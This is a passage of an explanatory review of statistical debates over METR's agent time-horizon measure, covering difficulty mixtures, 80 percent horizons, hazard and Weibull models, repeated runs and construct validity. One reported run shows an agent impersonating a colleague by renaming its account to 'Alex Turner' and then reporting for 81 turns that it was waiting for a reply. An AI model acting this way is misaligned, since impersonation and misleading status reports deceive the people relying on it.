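METR's data look more like the second pattern, and not only for GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian examined the sets of runs that one agent made on one task, and found that all the runs had the same result in 83 percent of the sets. If each run were an independent draw with the chance of success given by the fitted curve, the figure would be about 60 percent. (It would be that high because agents nearly always pass very short tasks and nearly always fail very long ones.)

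Another analysis that Zhao cites, by Merlet Echavarría, points to the same conclusion. It finds that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four times out of four is only about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the four-out-of-four length would be about seven times shorter than the horizon for an agent with GPT-5's slope. If agents either always passed or always failed a given task, the two lengths would be the same.

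METR's success curve therefore averages over easy and hard tasks, which makes it flatter than the curve for tasks of any one difficulty. Suppose half the tasks at every length are as hard for an agent as ordinary tasks five times as long, and the other half are as easy as ordinary tasks one fifth as long. If the agent has a horizon of one hour and a steep slope of 2 on ordinary tasks, it passes the easy one-hour tasks 96 percent of the time and the hard ones 4 percent of the time, so the average is still 50 percent.

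The 50 percent horizon is an hour in both senses, but the 80 percent horizon differs. The agent would pass an ordinary 30-minute task 80 percent of the time, so its 80 percent horizon in one sense is 30 minutes. Its chance on a 30-minute task picked at random is only 56 percent, because it almost always passes the easy ones and usually fails the hard ones. A random task has to be about ten minutes long for the agent to have an 80 percent chance, so its horizon in the other sense is about ten minutes.

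### Moss's 80 percent horizons

Moss calls these the typical horizon, which refers to a task of average difficulty for its length, and the marginal horizon, which refers to a task picked at random. Moss fitted a two-parameter model to METR's data in which the difficulty of a task rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task. The random amounts were so large that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the multiple is roughly 23.

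For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculates a typical 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, where METR had published about 15 minutes. Moss argues that the marginal figure is the one that matters in practice, because a user doesn't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard for its length. The marginal horizon for the best models is roughly six minutes. Moss thinks this sounds short, but is willing to believe it for work that an agent has to get right on the first try.

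The post originally said that METR's figures were roughly typical horizons. In the comments, METR's side replied that they were closer to marginal ones, because the fitted curve already reflects the unusually hard tasks. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's figures were marginal horizons either. The results support that doubt. For the newest model in the data at the time, METR's 80 percent horizon was 42 minutes, between Moss's marginal horizon of about five minutes and typical horizon of about 110 minutes.

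A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and calculated marginal horizons using only tasks that baseliners had completed. These horizons were about twice METR's published figures for recent models, rather than a tenth of them. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks that have only an estimated human time. If an estimator rates a task at four hours but it takes people one, agents will find it surprisingly easy for a four-hour task, and Moss's model counts this error in the time as variation in difficulty.

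Moss's spread is therefore probably too wide as a measure of difficulty alone, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true marginal horizon is likely longer than 0.8 minutes. How much longer is hard to determine without the individual baseliners' times, which Moss did not have. Careful analyses disagree by more than a factor of ten, so an 80 percent horizon is much less certain than its position on METR's page suggests. This dispute does not affect the 50 percent horizon, because the typical and marginal horizons are equal at that level in Moss's model.

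Choosing between the typical and the marginal horizon changes forecasts less than it changes the horizons themselves. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the revised version of the post, Moss estimates that the 80 percent horizon will reach one month in February 2029 under the typical definition and in October 2030 under the marginal one. This assumes that ability keeps rising linearly and the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so a 26-fold difference takes only 20 months to make up.

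The straight line is an assumption. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time, including one that speeds up and one that levels off, and all four fitted the results about equally well. The 50 percent horizon reaches a month in September 2028 with the straight line and in November 2027 with the accelerating curve. With the levelling-off curve, it almost never reaches a month.

### Testing the straight line

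Moss and Liu and colleagues both assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, as METR does. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026. They used the 228 tasks of TH1.1, which belong to 79 families, and the results of 26 AIs, up to Claude Mythos Preview. Their basic equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the agent's ability, $\beta$ is a slope that all agents share, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. If $f$ is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a shared slope, which Nguyen and Fithian took as their baseline because it predicts better than separate slopes.

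Their Model 1 replaces the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end. The only restriction on its shape is that difficulty never falls as human time rises. All the agents share one spline, so its shape describes the tasks rather than any particular agent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had already fitted a separate spline for each agent, but these did not beat the baseline.

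Model 2 is an explanatory item response model. Each task's latent difficulty is the sum of the amount the spline predicts from human time, an amount shared by the task's family, and an amount specific to the task. The family amount replaces METR's rule of giving less weight to tasks from large families. Model 2 also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. Task difficulty doesn't explain all of this agreement, because a task may suit one agent better than another of the same ability. Model 2 therefore counts eight identical results on one task as less evidence than eight results on different tasks.

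Nguyen and Fithian find an agent's horizon under Model 2 by averaging its chance of success over the distribution of difficulties at each task length. Their horizons therefore refer to a randomly chosen task of a given length, as Moss's marginal horizons do.

A more flexible curve always matches the data it was fitted to at least as well as a less flexible one, so they tested the models on data not used in the fitting. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. Because they left out entire families, a model could not predict results on one crossword task well just because it had been fitted to another.

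Two of the four scores for the predictions measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual passes and fails. The other two measure whether agents pass tasks shorter than their estimated horizon and fail longer ones, one using the 50 percent horizon and the other the 80 percent horizon. Each score is calculated with every task weighted equally, with every task family weighted equally, and with METR's compromise weighting, which gives 12 measures in all. Model 1 and Model 2 beat the baseline on all 12.

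Most of the improvement comes from agents with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which are models from around the time of GPT-4. The combined comparison gives clear evidence of an improvement, but for most individual agents the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest agents, the baseline and the new models produce almost the same curve, so the result gives little reason to revise the horizon of GPT-5 or anything newer.

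The older agents' horizons change because the spline is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes, though it is close to a straight line for most task lengths.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30-minute tasks are only 0.3 logits harder than two-minute tasks. An agent with a two-minute horizon would then pass 43 percent of 30-minute tasks, compared with about 10 percent if difficulty rose in a straight line with GPT-5's slope. It would have to reach only 50 percent for its horizon to become 30 minutes, so a small improvement, or a small error in the measured success rate, could multiply its horizon by 15. For some of the agents in this range, Nguyen and Fithian's new horizons fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals.

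The flat stretch is consistent with the good straight-line fit that Liu and colleagues found, because it covers about four of the suite's 17 doublings and difficulty rises fairly steadily on either side of it. Moss also looked for curvature and saw "not too much" of it. Nguyen and Fithian agree that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite, but they object that it predicts poorly within the flat stretch.

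### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

Equal multiples of the horizon take up equal space on the logarithmic axis of METR's chart, but they don't always represent equal amounts of progress. Within the flat stretch, an agent can increase its horizon tenfold with only a slight improvement, whereas the next tenfold increase requires a much larger one.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared the success rates of successive agents at several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. An agent with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differed little in success rate at any of these lengths, compared with other pairs whose horizons were a similar multiple apart.

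Outside the flat stretch, equal multiples of the horizon mean roughly equal gains, in the sense that each doubling improves the odds of passing any given task by about the same factor. This held for tasks of up to 30 hours but may not hold for longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again, or rise steeply, beyond the current range, and that checks on a straight-line model would not detect this. Kinniment and colleagues introduced the longer tasks of TH2 a month later, so the conversion from time to difficulty needs checking again for those tasks.

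A more basic objection would apply even if the line were perfectly straight. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in ability. Suppose your chance of beating somebody on a maths test rises from 50 percent to 73 and then to 88. Each rise is one unit of ability in a Rasch model, but you did not necessarily improve at mathematics by the same amount both times. Lewis makes the same point about IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be as large an increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The scores are equally spaced because of how the test's designers built the scale.

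Measuring progress in hours instead of multiples doesn't help. As Lewis points out, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would then be larger than all the progress before it. On TH1.1, that step added about 6 hours 40 minutes, more than Claude Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Few people would accept that description of progress, so a logarithmic scale is more sensible. But the passes and fails can't show that it is correct, because any rescaling of ability that keeps the agents in the same order can reproduce the same success rates if the formula for the curve changes with it.

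The steady doubling of the horizon implies that AI's *ability* grows at a steady rate only if log-odds are the right way to measure ability. The doubling itself doesn't depend on this assumption. Measuring ability in log-odds is a reasonable convention for comparing two agents on METR's tasks, but it gives much weaker support to an argument that AI is, say, halfway to some level of general intelligence.

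### Ability without human time

Model 2 produces an ability score, $\alpha$, and a horizon for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability scores next to METR's published horizons. Since ability has no unit, they first stretched and shifted the scores to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The match had an $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a line. The adjusted scores were visibly closer to METR's horizons than Model 2's horizons were.

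This result seems odd at first. METR sets out to estimate a length of time, but its published figures agree better with a score that doesn't involve time than with a more careful estimate of that time.

The Rasch model and METR's method put the agents in nearly the same order partly because both depend mainly on the total score. If all agents attempt the same tasks, an agent's ability estimate in the Rasch model depends only on its total score, not on which tasks it passed. The same is true of METR's formula when the slope is shared and the weights are equal. Lewis likewise describes METR's horizon as roughly an exponential function of the total score on the suite.

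However, Nguyen and Fithian say the spacings of the agents would not have matched if the spline had been further from a straight line. An agent's ability score depends on its results on all 228 tasks, and the flat stretch affects only some of them, so METR's straight line was close enough to get the abilities right. But an agent's horizon depends on the conversion at a single length, so the straight line gives the wrong time if that length is between two and 30 minutes.

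GPT-4, for example, has a horizon of about four minutes. Its height on METR's chart is a good summary of how well it did on the whole suite compared with other models. The value of four minutes is much less certain, because four-minute and 15-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, and small changes in the data or the method could move the horizon from one length to the other. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if the conversion isn't a straight line, METR's figure should not be called a time horizon, though it may still be valuable as a measure of ability.

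Readers can therefore rely on the chart to compare agents or to tell whether progress has sped up, even where human time is a poor label for difficulty. An employer who wants to know how long a task an agent can handle also needs the label to be accurate. For recent agents, with horizons of several hours, the label is probably roughly accurate on METR's own tasks, since the flat stretch ends at 30 minutes.

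Reading the chart this way still assumes that a single number can describe an agent's ability. Nguyen and Fithian assume this too, along with the tasks being representative of real work and human time meaning the same thing from one task to the next. Results on METR's suite give some support for using a single number. Kwa and colleagues compared which tasks different models succeed at and found an average correlation of about 0.73, so tasks that are hard for one model are largely hard for others. But a single number doesn't capture all the differences, since Model 2 needed its extra allowance for tasks that suit one agent better than another. On other kinds of test, one number is clearly too few. In the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, explaining most of the differences between models took three separate scores, for strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness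 and contextual harm.

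## The view that agents fail because tasks are long

Item response theory treats every task as one question, whether it takes a person three seconds or 30 hours, and leaves out what happens during the task. Another view is that longer tasks are harder for agents because they have more steps, and an agent can go wrong at any step. Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, turned this idea into a simple mathematical model in 2025 and revised it in February 2026. A statistical paper from November 2026 weakens the case for both versions.

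### A half-life for agents

The model comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard stays constant throughout a task. Time here is measured by how long a person would need, so the agent faces the same chance of failing for each minute of human work, however fast it works.

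If the hazard is $\lambda$ per minute, the chance of getting through a task of $t$ minutes is $e^{-\lambda t}$. This equals one half at the 50 percent horizon $h$, so $\lambda = \ln 2 / h$, and the chance of success is

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so the horizon is a half-life. GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes on TH1.0 would mean that it has about a 0.5% chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

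In this model, the chance of getting through an hour of work is the same whether the hour is one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through each day has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both.

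Solving the formula for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

For 80 percent, $\log_2(1/0.8)$ is 0.32, so the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent one. The table applies the formula to other success rates. Its last column gives Ord's rounded estimates of how much later each horizon reaches a given length than the 50 percent horizon does, if horizons double every seven months.

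| Success rate | Share of the 50 percent horizon | For GPT-5 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 44 minutes | 1 year |
| 90% | 0.15 | 21 minutes | 2 years |
| 99% | 1/70 | 2 minutes | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 12 seconds | 6 years |

The model would also explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time for the horizons at 50 and 80 percent success. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizon at any success rate doubles in that time.

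Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord called for a proper statistical test. The main argument for the exponential curve was that it is simpler, because it needs one number per agent and METR's needs two. If the exponential model is right, it suggests that success on a long task depends on getting every part right, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

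### How far the figures depart from the rule

Ord looked most closely at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, and the rule predicts 0.32. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. The gap is larger for GPT-5, for which the rule predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes and METR reported 26.

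Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon was generally four to six times the 80 percent horizon. Under a constant hazard, it would be 3.1 times as long, and noise alone should produce ratios both above and below that figure. Agents do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard implies, given how they do on long ones.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Zhao refitted METR's data with a slightly different procedure, and the resulting slopes imply an 80 percent horizon for GPT-5 of about 35 minutes on TH1.0 and about 42 minutes on TH1.1. The constant-hazard rule would give 39 and 78 minutes, respectively. GPT-5 may therefore be quite close to a constant hazard on TH1.0, the older suite.

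Human baseliners depart much further from the rule. Their success rate was about 50 percent at an hour and a half and still above 20 percent at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.4 percent. (Ord gives 6.25 percent, but that is the prediction for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also suggested that the curve may pool people of different ability, which can make the hazard appear to decline even when it is constant for each person.

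### A hazard that declines

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data in January 2026 using the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

The new parameter, $\kappa$, is called the shape. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. If the shape is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for an ageing machine. If it is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the agent's progress doubles.

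Zhao reports that Hamilton's shape parameters were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because every model had a shape significantly below 1. A better fit would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The shape had also barely changed as models improved over the years, and progress had come from a lower hazard at every point in the task.

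Suppose a person and an agent have the same 50 percent horizon, but the person has a shape parameter of 0.37 and the agent has one of 0.6. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, the person succeeds 20 percent of the time and the agent 6 percent. On a task one tenth as long as the horizon, the person succeeds 74 percent of the time and the agent 84 percent. For a given horizon, a lower shape parameter therefore raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones.

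GPT-5's two published horizons on TH1.0 correspond to a Weibull shape of 0.68, within Hamilton's range. The table compares the three curves.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 9 minutes | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Success at 26 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Success at 2 h 17 min | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 8 hours | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Success at 30 hours | 0.01% | 2% | 10% |
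| 99 percent horizon | 2 minutes | 17 seconds | 33 seconds |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve are hard to tell apart for tasks of medium length but diverge for very short and very long ones. Hamilton found that METR's fitted slightly better overall, while Ord slightly preferred the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism. In one of Ord's examples, the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth of the one from METR's curve. The gap is much smaller in the table, where both curves have to pass through the same two points. Ord concluded that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain", though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

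Ord was puzzled by the results for Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50 percent horizon but only an average 80 percent horizon. A lower shape value, closer to that of humans, would produce this pattern, but the model's estimated shape was similar to the other agents'. Ord thought the data for any one model might be too noisy.

A declining hazard also had some theoretical support. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had argued against the common claim that a language model's errors must pile up exponentially as its output grows. According to the paper, only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and the rest get easier to predict as context accumulates. It predicted that accuracy would decay at worst as a stretched exponential, which is a Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1. But this argument is about the length of a text, and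 METR's tasks differ in many other ways.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR's success curve compares an agent's results on ten-minute tasks with its results on different tasks that take an hour or a day, and doesn't track the agent through any single task. Zhao argues that no curve of this kind, however precisely METR measures it, can show that the hazard declines within a task.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of failure within each task, but half the tasks at each length are hard for it, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours.

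| Human time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% |

The hazard never falls during any task, but it seems to when only the last column is considered. The success rate there is 71 percent at one hour. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 50 percent at two hours, 25 percent at four and 6 percent at eight. The actual rate at eight hours is 25 percent. By then the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so the remaining successes come almost entirely from the easy ones, where the hazard was low from the start.

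Demographers have known this effect for decades, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote in 2025. Zhao worked out exactly what it permits. If the slope of METR's curve is 1 or less, a suitable mixture of tasks with constant hazards reproduces the curve perfectly, and so does a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The Weibull shape within single tasks, $k$, can take any value equal to or above the slope. GPT-5's published slope of 0.83 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls slightly ($k = 0.83$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or rises steeply ($k = 2$). It rules out only a hazard that falls faster ($k < 0.83$).

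A slope above 1 would be more informative, because a mixture of constant or falling hazards can't produce it. In Zhao's refit, GPT-5's slope is 1.11 on TH1.0 and 0.79 on TH1.1, so even this limited inference depends on the task suite.

The same objection applies to Hamilton's shapes. Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on every task and a wide spread of difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, although the shape within every task was 1. Another problem with the human value of 0.37 is that it pools the results of many different people. Ord reasonably changed his mind in response to the shapes, but they are not evidence that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

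### What repeated runs add

The difficulty of a task stays the same from one run to the next, and Zhao uses this to separate the two explanations.

If an agent has a constant hazard on a task, it is exactly as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour version as in a single run of a two-hour version, because it faces the same hazard for two hours in total. For example, an agent with an 80 percent chance of getting through one hour has a 64 percent chance of success in either case. The two probabilities are equal at every level of difficulty, so their averages over a mixture of easy and hard tasks are also equal.

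If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first. A two-hour task is then harder than two one-hour runs, and the single task that matches them is shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer. In symbols,

$$m_2(t) = S\big(2^{1/k}\, t\big)$$

where $S(t)$ is the average success rate on tasks of length $t$, $m_2(t)$ is the average chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, and $k$ is again the shape within a task. For a one-hour task, the matching length is two hours when $k = 1$, 85 minutes when $k = 2$ and about three hours when $k = 0.6$.

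Zhao applied this to about 64,000 runs from TH1.0 and TH1.1. On TH1.0, GPT-5 was as likely to succeed at both of two one-hour tasks as at a single task of about 74 minutes, with a 95 percent interval of 65 to 87 minutes. With a constant hazard, the single task would be 120 minutes long, so the much shorter length indicates a rising hazard. For each of the other four leading models on TH1.0, the entire interval also indicated a rising hazard.

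These estimates use only pairs of runs that METR launched at different times. Runs from the same batch might agree for reasons such as a shared technical fault, and that agreement would look like a rising hazard.

The result is weaker on TH1.1. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, the data pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models. When the runs came from different batches, only five models had enough data, and it pointed to a rising hazard for three of them. When Zhao used only the tasks that baseliners had timed, the data pointed to a rising hazard for none of the ten. Zhao could not establish why the source of the human times matters so much, but errors in the times or differences between the kinds of task might explain it.

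The main analyses found no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model on either suite. Zhao describes this as a failure to find a decline, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

The repeated runs are also evidence against the simplest reading of Ord's first model, in which an agent has one half-life for all tasks. Each run of a task at the horizon length would then have an independent 50% chance of success, but GPT-5's repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome far too often for that.

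### What the reanalysis cannot check

The formula assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Comparing different batches helps, but some faults could affect every batch. Zhao's test for dependence between runs was too weak to rule out a problem for the TH1.0 models.

It also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun were unrelated to the results. If METR had rerun hard, long tasks more often, the estimate could be very wrong. In one of Zhao's examples, that kind of selection makes a constant hazard look like a declining one.

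The estimates also assume that METR chose the right type of curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty does not rise in a straight line and may barely rise between tasks of four and 15 minutes. But for the strongest agents, their more flexible curves were almost the same as METR's.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. Without it, a $k$ above 1 means only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than in proportion to human time, and doesn't describe what happens during a task. A two-hour task might require an idea that no one-hour task requires, and the agent might be bound to fail from the start. METR has never tested an agent on the same task at two lengths, so its data can't distinguish this case from one in which errors build up.

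The time a task takes a human may not be the right measure of its length for an agent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. On software tasks, the models completed an average of 90 percent of the work on the shortest tasks and 44 percent on the longest. On document processing, the average barely changed, from 74 to 71 percent. Since the tasks were different at each length, this comparison has the same weakness as METR's curve. Still, if every minute of human time added its own risk of failure, the models should have done much worse on two-hour document tasks than on five-minute ones.

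### Experiments that lengthen one task

The direct way to test whether length causes failure is to make the same task longer and change nothing else. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with a deliberately easy task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a list of common words, each with a number attached. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

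Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of still being correct after 15 turns. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which is inconsistent with a constant hazard.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. Even when they made every answer in the record correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and more errors produced a larger drop. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when the record contains its earlier ones. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone caused little loss of accuracy, but self-conditioning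 remained.

This is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose the errors themselves. Its relevance to current agents is less clear. The agents at the top of METR's chart use reasoning models, and Qwen3 models that reason in writing before answering were unaffected by past errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a related test, where models had to do all the steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

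Reasoning models still have limits of this kind. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models, including GPT-5, could repeat one operation many times without tools, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsed. The data ruled out a constant error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task. Longer strings were therefore disproportionately harder, but the study compared accuracy on whole strings, so it doesn't show whether the risk of error rises as a model works through one. A model might instead handle a long string worse from the first letter onwards.

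Agents with tools show a similar sharp drop. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in web browsing, databases, operating systems and simulated robotics by adding necessary steps or joining tasks together. The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet fell slowly at first and then steeply. But the added steps often brought new conditions and subgoals, so the longer tasks were also more complicated.

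A smooth curve can hide such changes. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on four artificial tasks at several lengths. An exponential curve fit best of three candidates in 28 of the 36 model-task pairs. Yet in one task, which required following a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87 percent of the time with eight links and 13 percent with 16. A constant hazard would have given 76 percent with 16 links.

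Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. That doesn't quite follow, because hazard is the chance of a *first* failure, while these averages include steps that went wrong because of an earlier mistake.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, avoids this problem by scoring different kinds of error separately over 400 steps. A small model, working without written reasoning, had to number each record, do a short calculation and say whether it had seen the record's code before. It never got the number wrong in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the calculations stayed roughly stable, but its hazard of error in recognising repeated codes rose about sixfold after step 200.

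Even that rise seems to reflect harder steps rather than fatigue, since there was more to remember late in the task. The model was no worse by then at recognising codes from five or 40 steps earlier. The additional errors came from codes that had appeared 150 or 300 steps before, and from new codes that it wrongly identified as repeats. A single hazard for the whole task would average over three components that behaved differently.

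### Recovery from mistakes

How long an agent can keep going also depends on whether it notices and repairs its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small model. An agent has a 3 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, and until it repairs the mistake, each further step has a 5 percent chance of ruining the task for good. About 10 percent of runs avoid ruining the task over 100 steps if the agent can't repair mistakes, compared with about 60 percent if it has a 25 percent chance per step of repairing them.

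They also had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In half of the runs, the original mistake came within the first 18 percent. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence that it was a mistake before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it.

Mistakes that come early in a run don't necessarily show that the hazard is high at first and then falls, because a failure can itself make the run longer. In one reported run, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The mistake came early relative to the run's length mainly because the agent wasted so much time afterward.

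The mixture problem also arises here. According to figures they cite, GPT-4's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may have made the next attempt worse, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, or the edit may simply have been difficult.

### Whether the horizon measures endurance

A two-hour horizon is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises, so it doesn't give the agent's chance of getting through the next hour. Nor does it mean that the agent works well for two hours and then starts to fail. The controlled experiments show that length can cause failure, at least on artificial tasks where one slip spoils the result. The agents METR tests can often run their code, see an error and fix it, so nobody knows how much of their failure on long tasks is caused by length.

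The difference matters when such an agent is given an eight-hour job. With a constant hazard, the agent has a 6 percent chance of finishing the job in one go. Splitting it into eight one-hour stages would largely solve the problem, provided that someone can reliably check each stage and restart it after a failure. Each attempt at a stage would succeed 71 percent of the time, so the agent would need about 11 attempts in total. If the agent fails because one stage is beyond its ability, splitting the job only shows which stage that is, and retrying that stage doesn't help. The agreement between GPT-5's runs suggests that this second situation is common.

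Zhao proposes an experiment that could separate these cases. Researchers would take one long task, create shorter versions that stop at successive points, and run an agent several times on each. They could also plant errors at chosen points to see whether the agent recovers. Until METR or someone else does this with realistic tasks, researchers can use a time horizon to describe which tasks an agent tends to complete, but not to make claims about its endurance.

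## The view that the figure does not measure capability

Some critics doubt that a time horizon measures anything useful. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), argues that METR's method has so many flaws, and that they compound so unpredictably, that nobody can draw a meaningful conclusion from the chart. When a reader commented on Transformer, the news site that ran the essay, that the chart must contain some information, Witkin replied that "the proper update is zero". Witkin accepts that AI is improving at software engineering, but does not think the chart shows how much or how fast.

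The dispute is about construct validity, meaning whether a number measures what people take it to measure. More careful statistics won't settle it, because Fithian and Nguyen assume that METR's tasks represent real ones and that human time has a fixed meaning.

Lewis points out that how good a test needs to be depends on the claim it is used to support. Even a mediocre test can show which of two people is better at maths, but not how much better. People mostly use METR's chart to support claims about amounts, such as the claim that AI's abilities double every few months, and these need a much closer link between the test and the ability.

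### A sample without a population

Unlike a poll result, which describes a definite group of voters, a 50 percent horizon does not describe a definite group of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition assumes that tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, but METR designed its tasks by hand and kept those that passed its quality checks.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis think this makes the vertical axis of the chart arbitrary. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, but they suggest that somebody could build two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. How long people take to count words depends almost entirely on the length of the passage, and a longer passage needn't make the task much harder for a machine.

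Songwriting raises the same problem. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years. Marcus and Davis ask whether a suite should average the two times, or include more of Dylan's songs because he wrote more. The question has no right answer until somebody decides which songs the suite should represent.

METR largely concedes the point. In its note on limitations, it describes the distribution behind the suite as "not super well-defined" and accepts that different reasonable ways of extending it could produce quite different trends. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent in the change from TH1.0 to TH1.1, which shows that the choice of tasks matters even when the same organisation chooses them both times.

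The force of this objection depends on what the horizon is claimed to measure. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical forum post, interprets METR as hoping for an "omnibenchmark" that could rate almost any model on almost any task. The horizon can't be that without a population of tasks. But the METR FAQ defines it more narrowly, as the length of task *in its suite* at which METR predicts a 50 percent success rate, and the objection doesn't undermine that definition.

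Almost every benchmark has this limitation. A maths score, for example, also depends on who chose the questions. But "two hours" doesn't obviously refer to a test the way "62 percent on this test" does. A suite of tasks drawn at random from all the issues a company's engineers closed in a year would represent a definite population, though the result would apply only to that company.

### The join between two sets of tasks

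The choice of tasks may also have affected the shape of the trend. METR's suite is essentially two benchmarks joined end to end, the very short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST ones. Lewis finds that models' overall scores began to rise faster once they passed about 25 percent, which is roughly where the SWAA tasks end. Models reached that score around 2024, when growth in the horizon also seemed to speed up.

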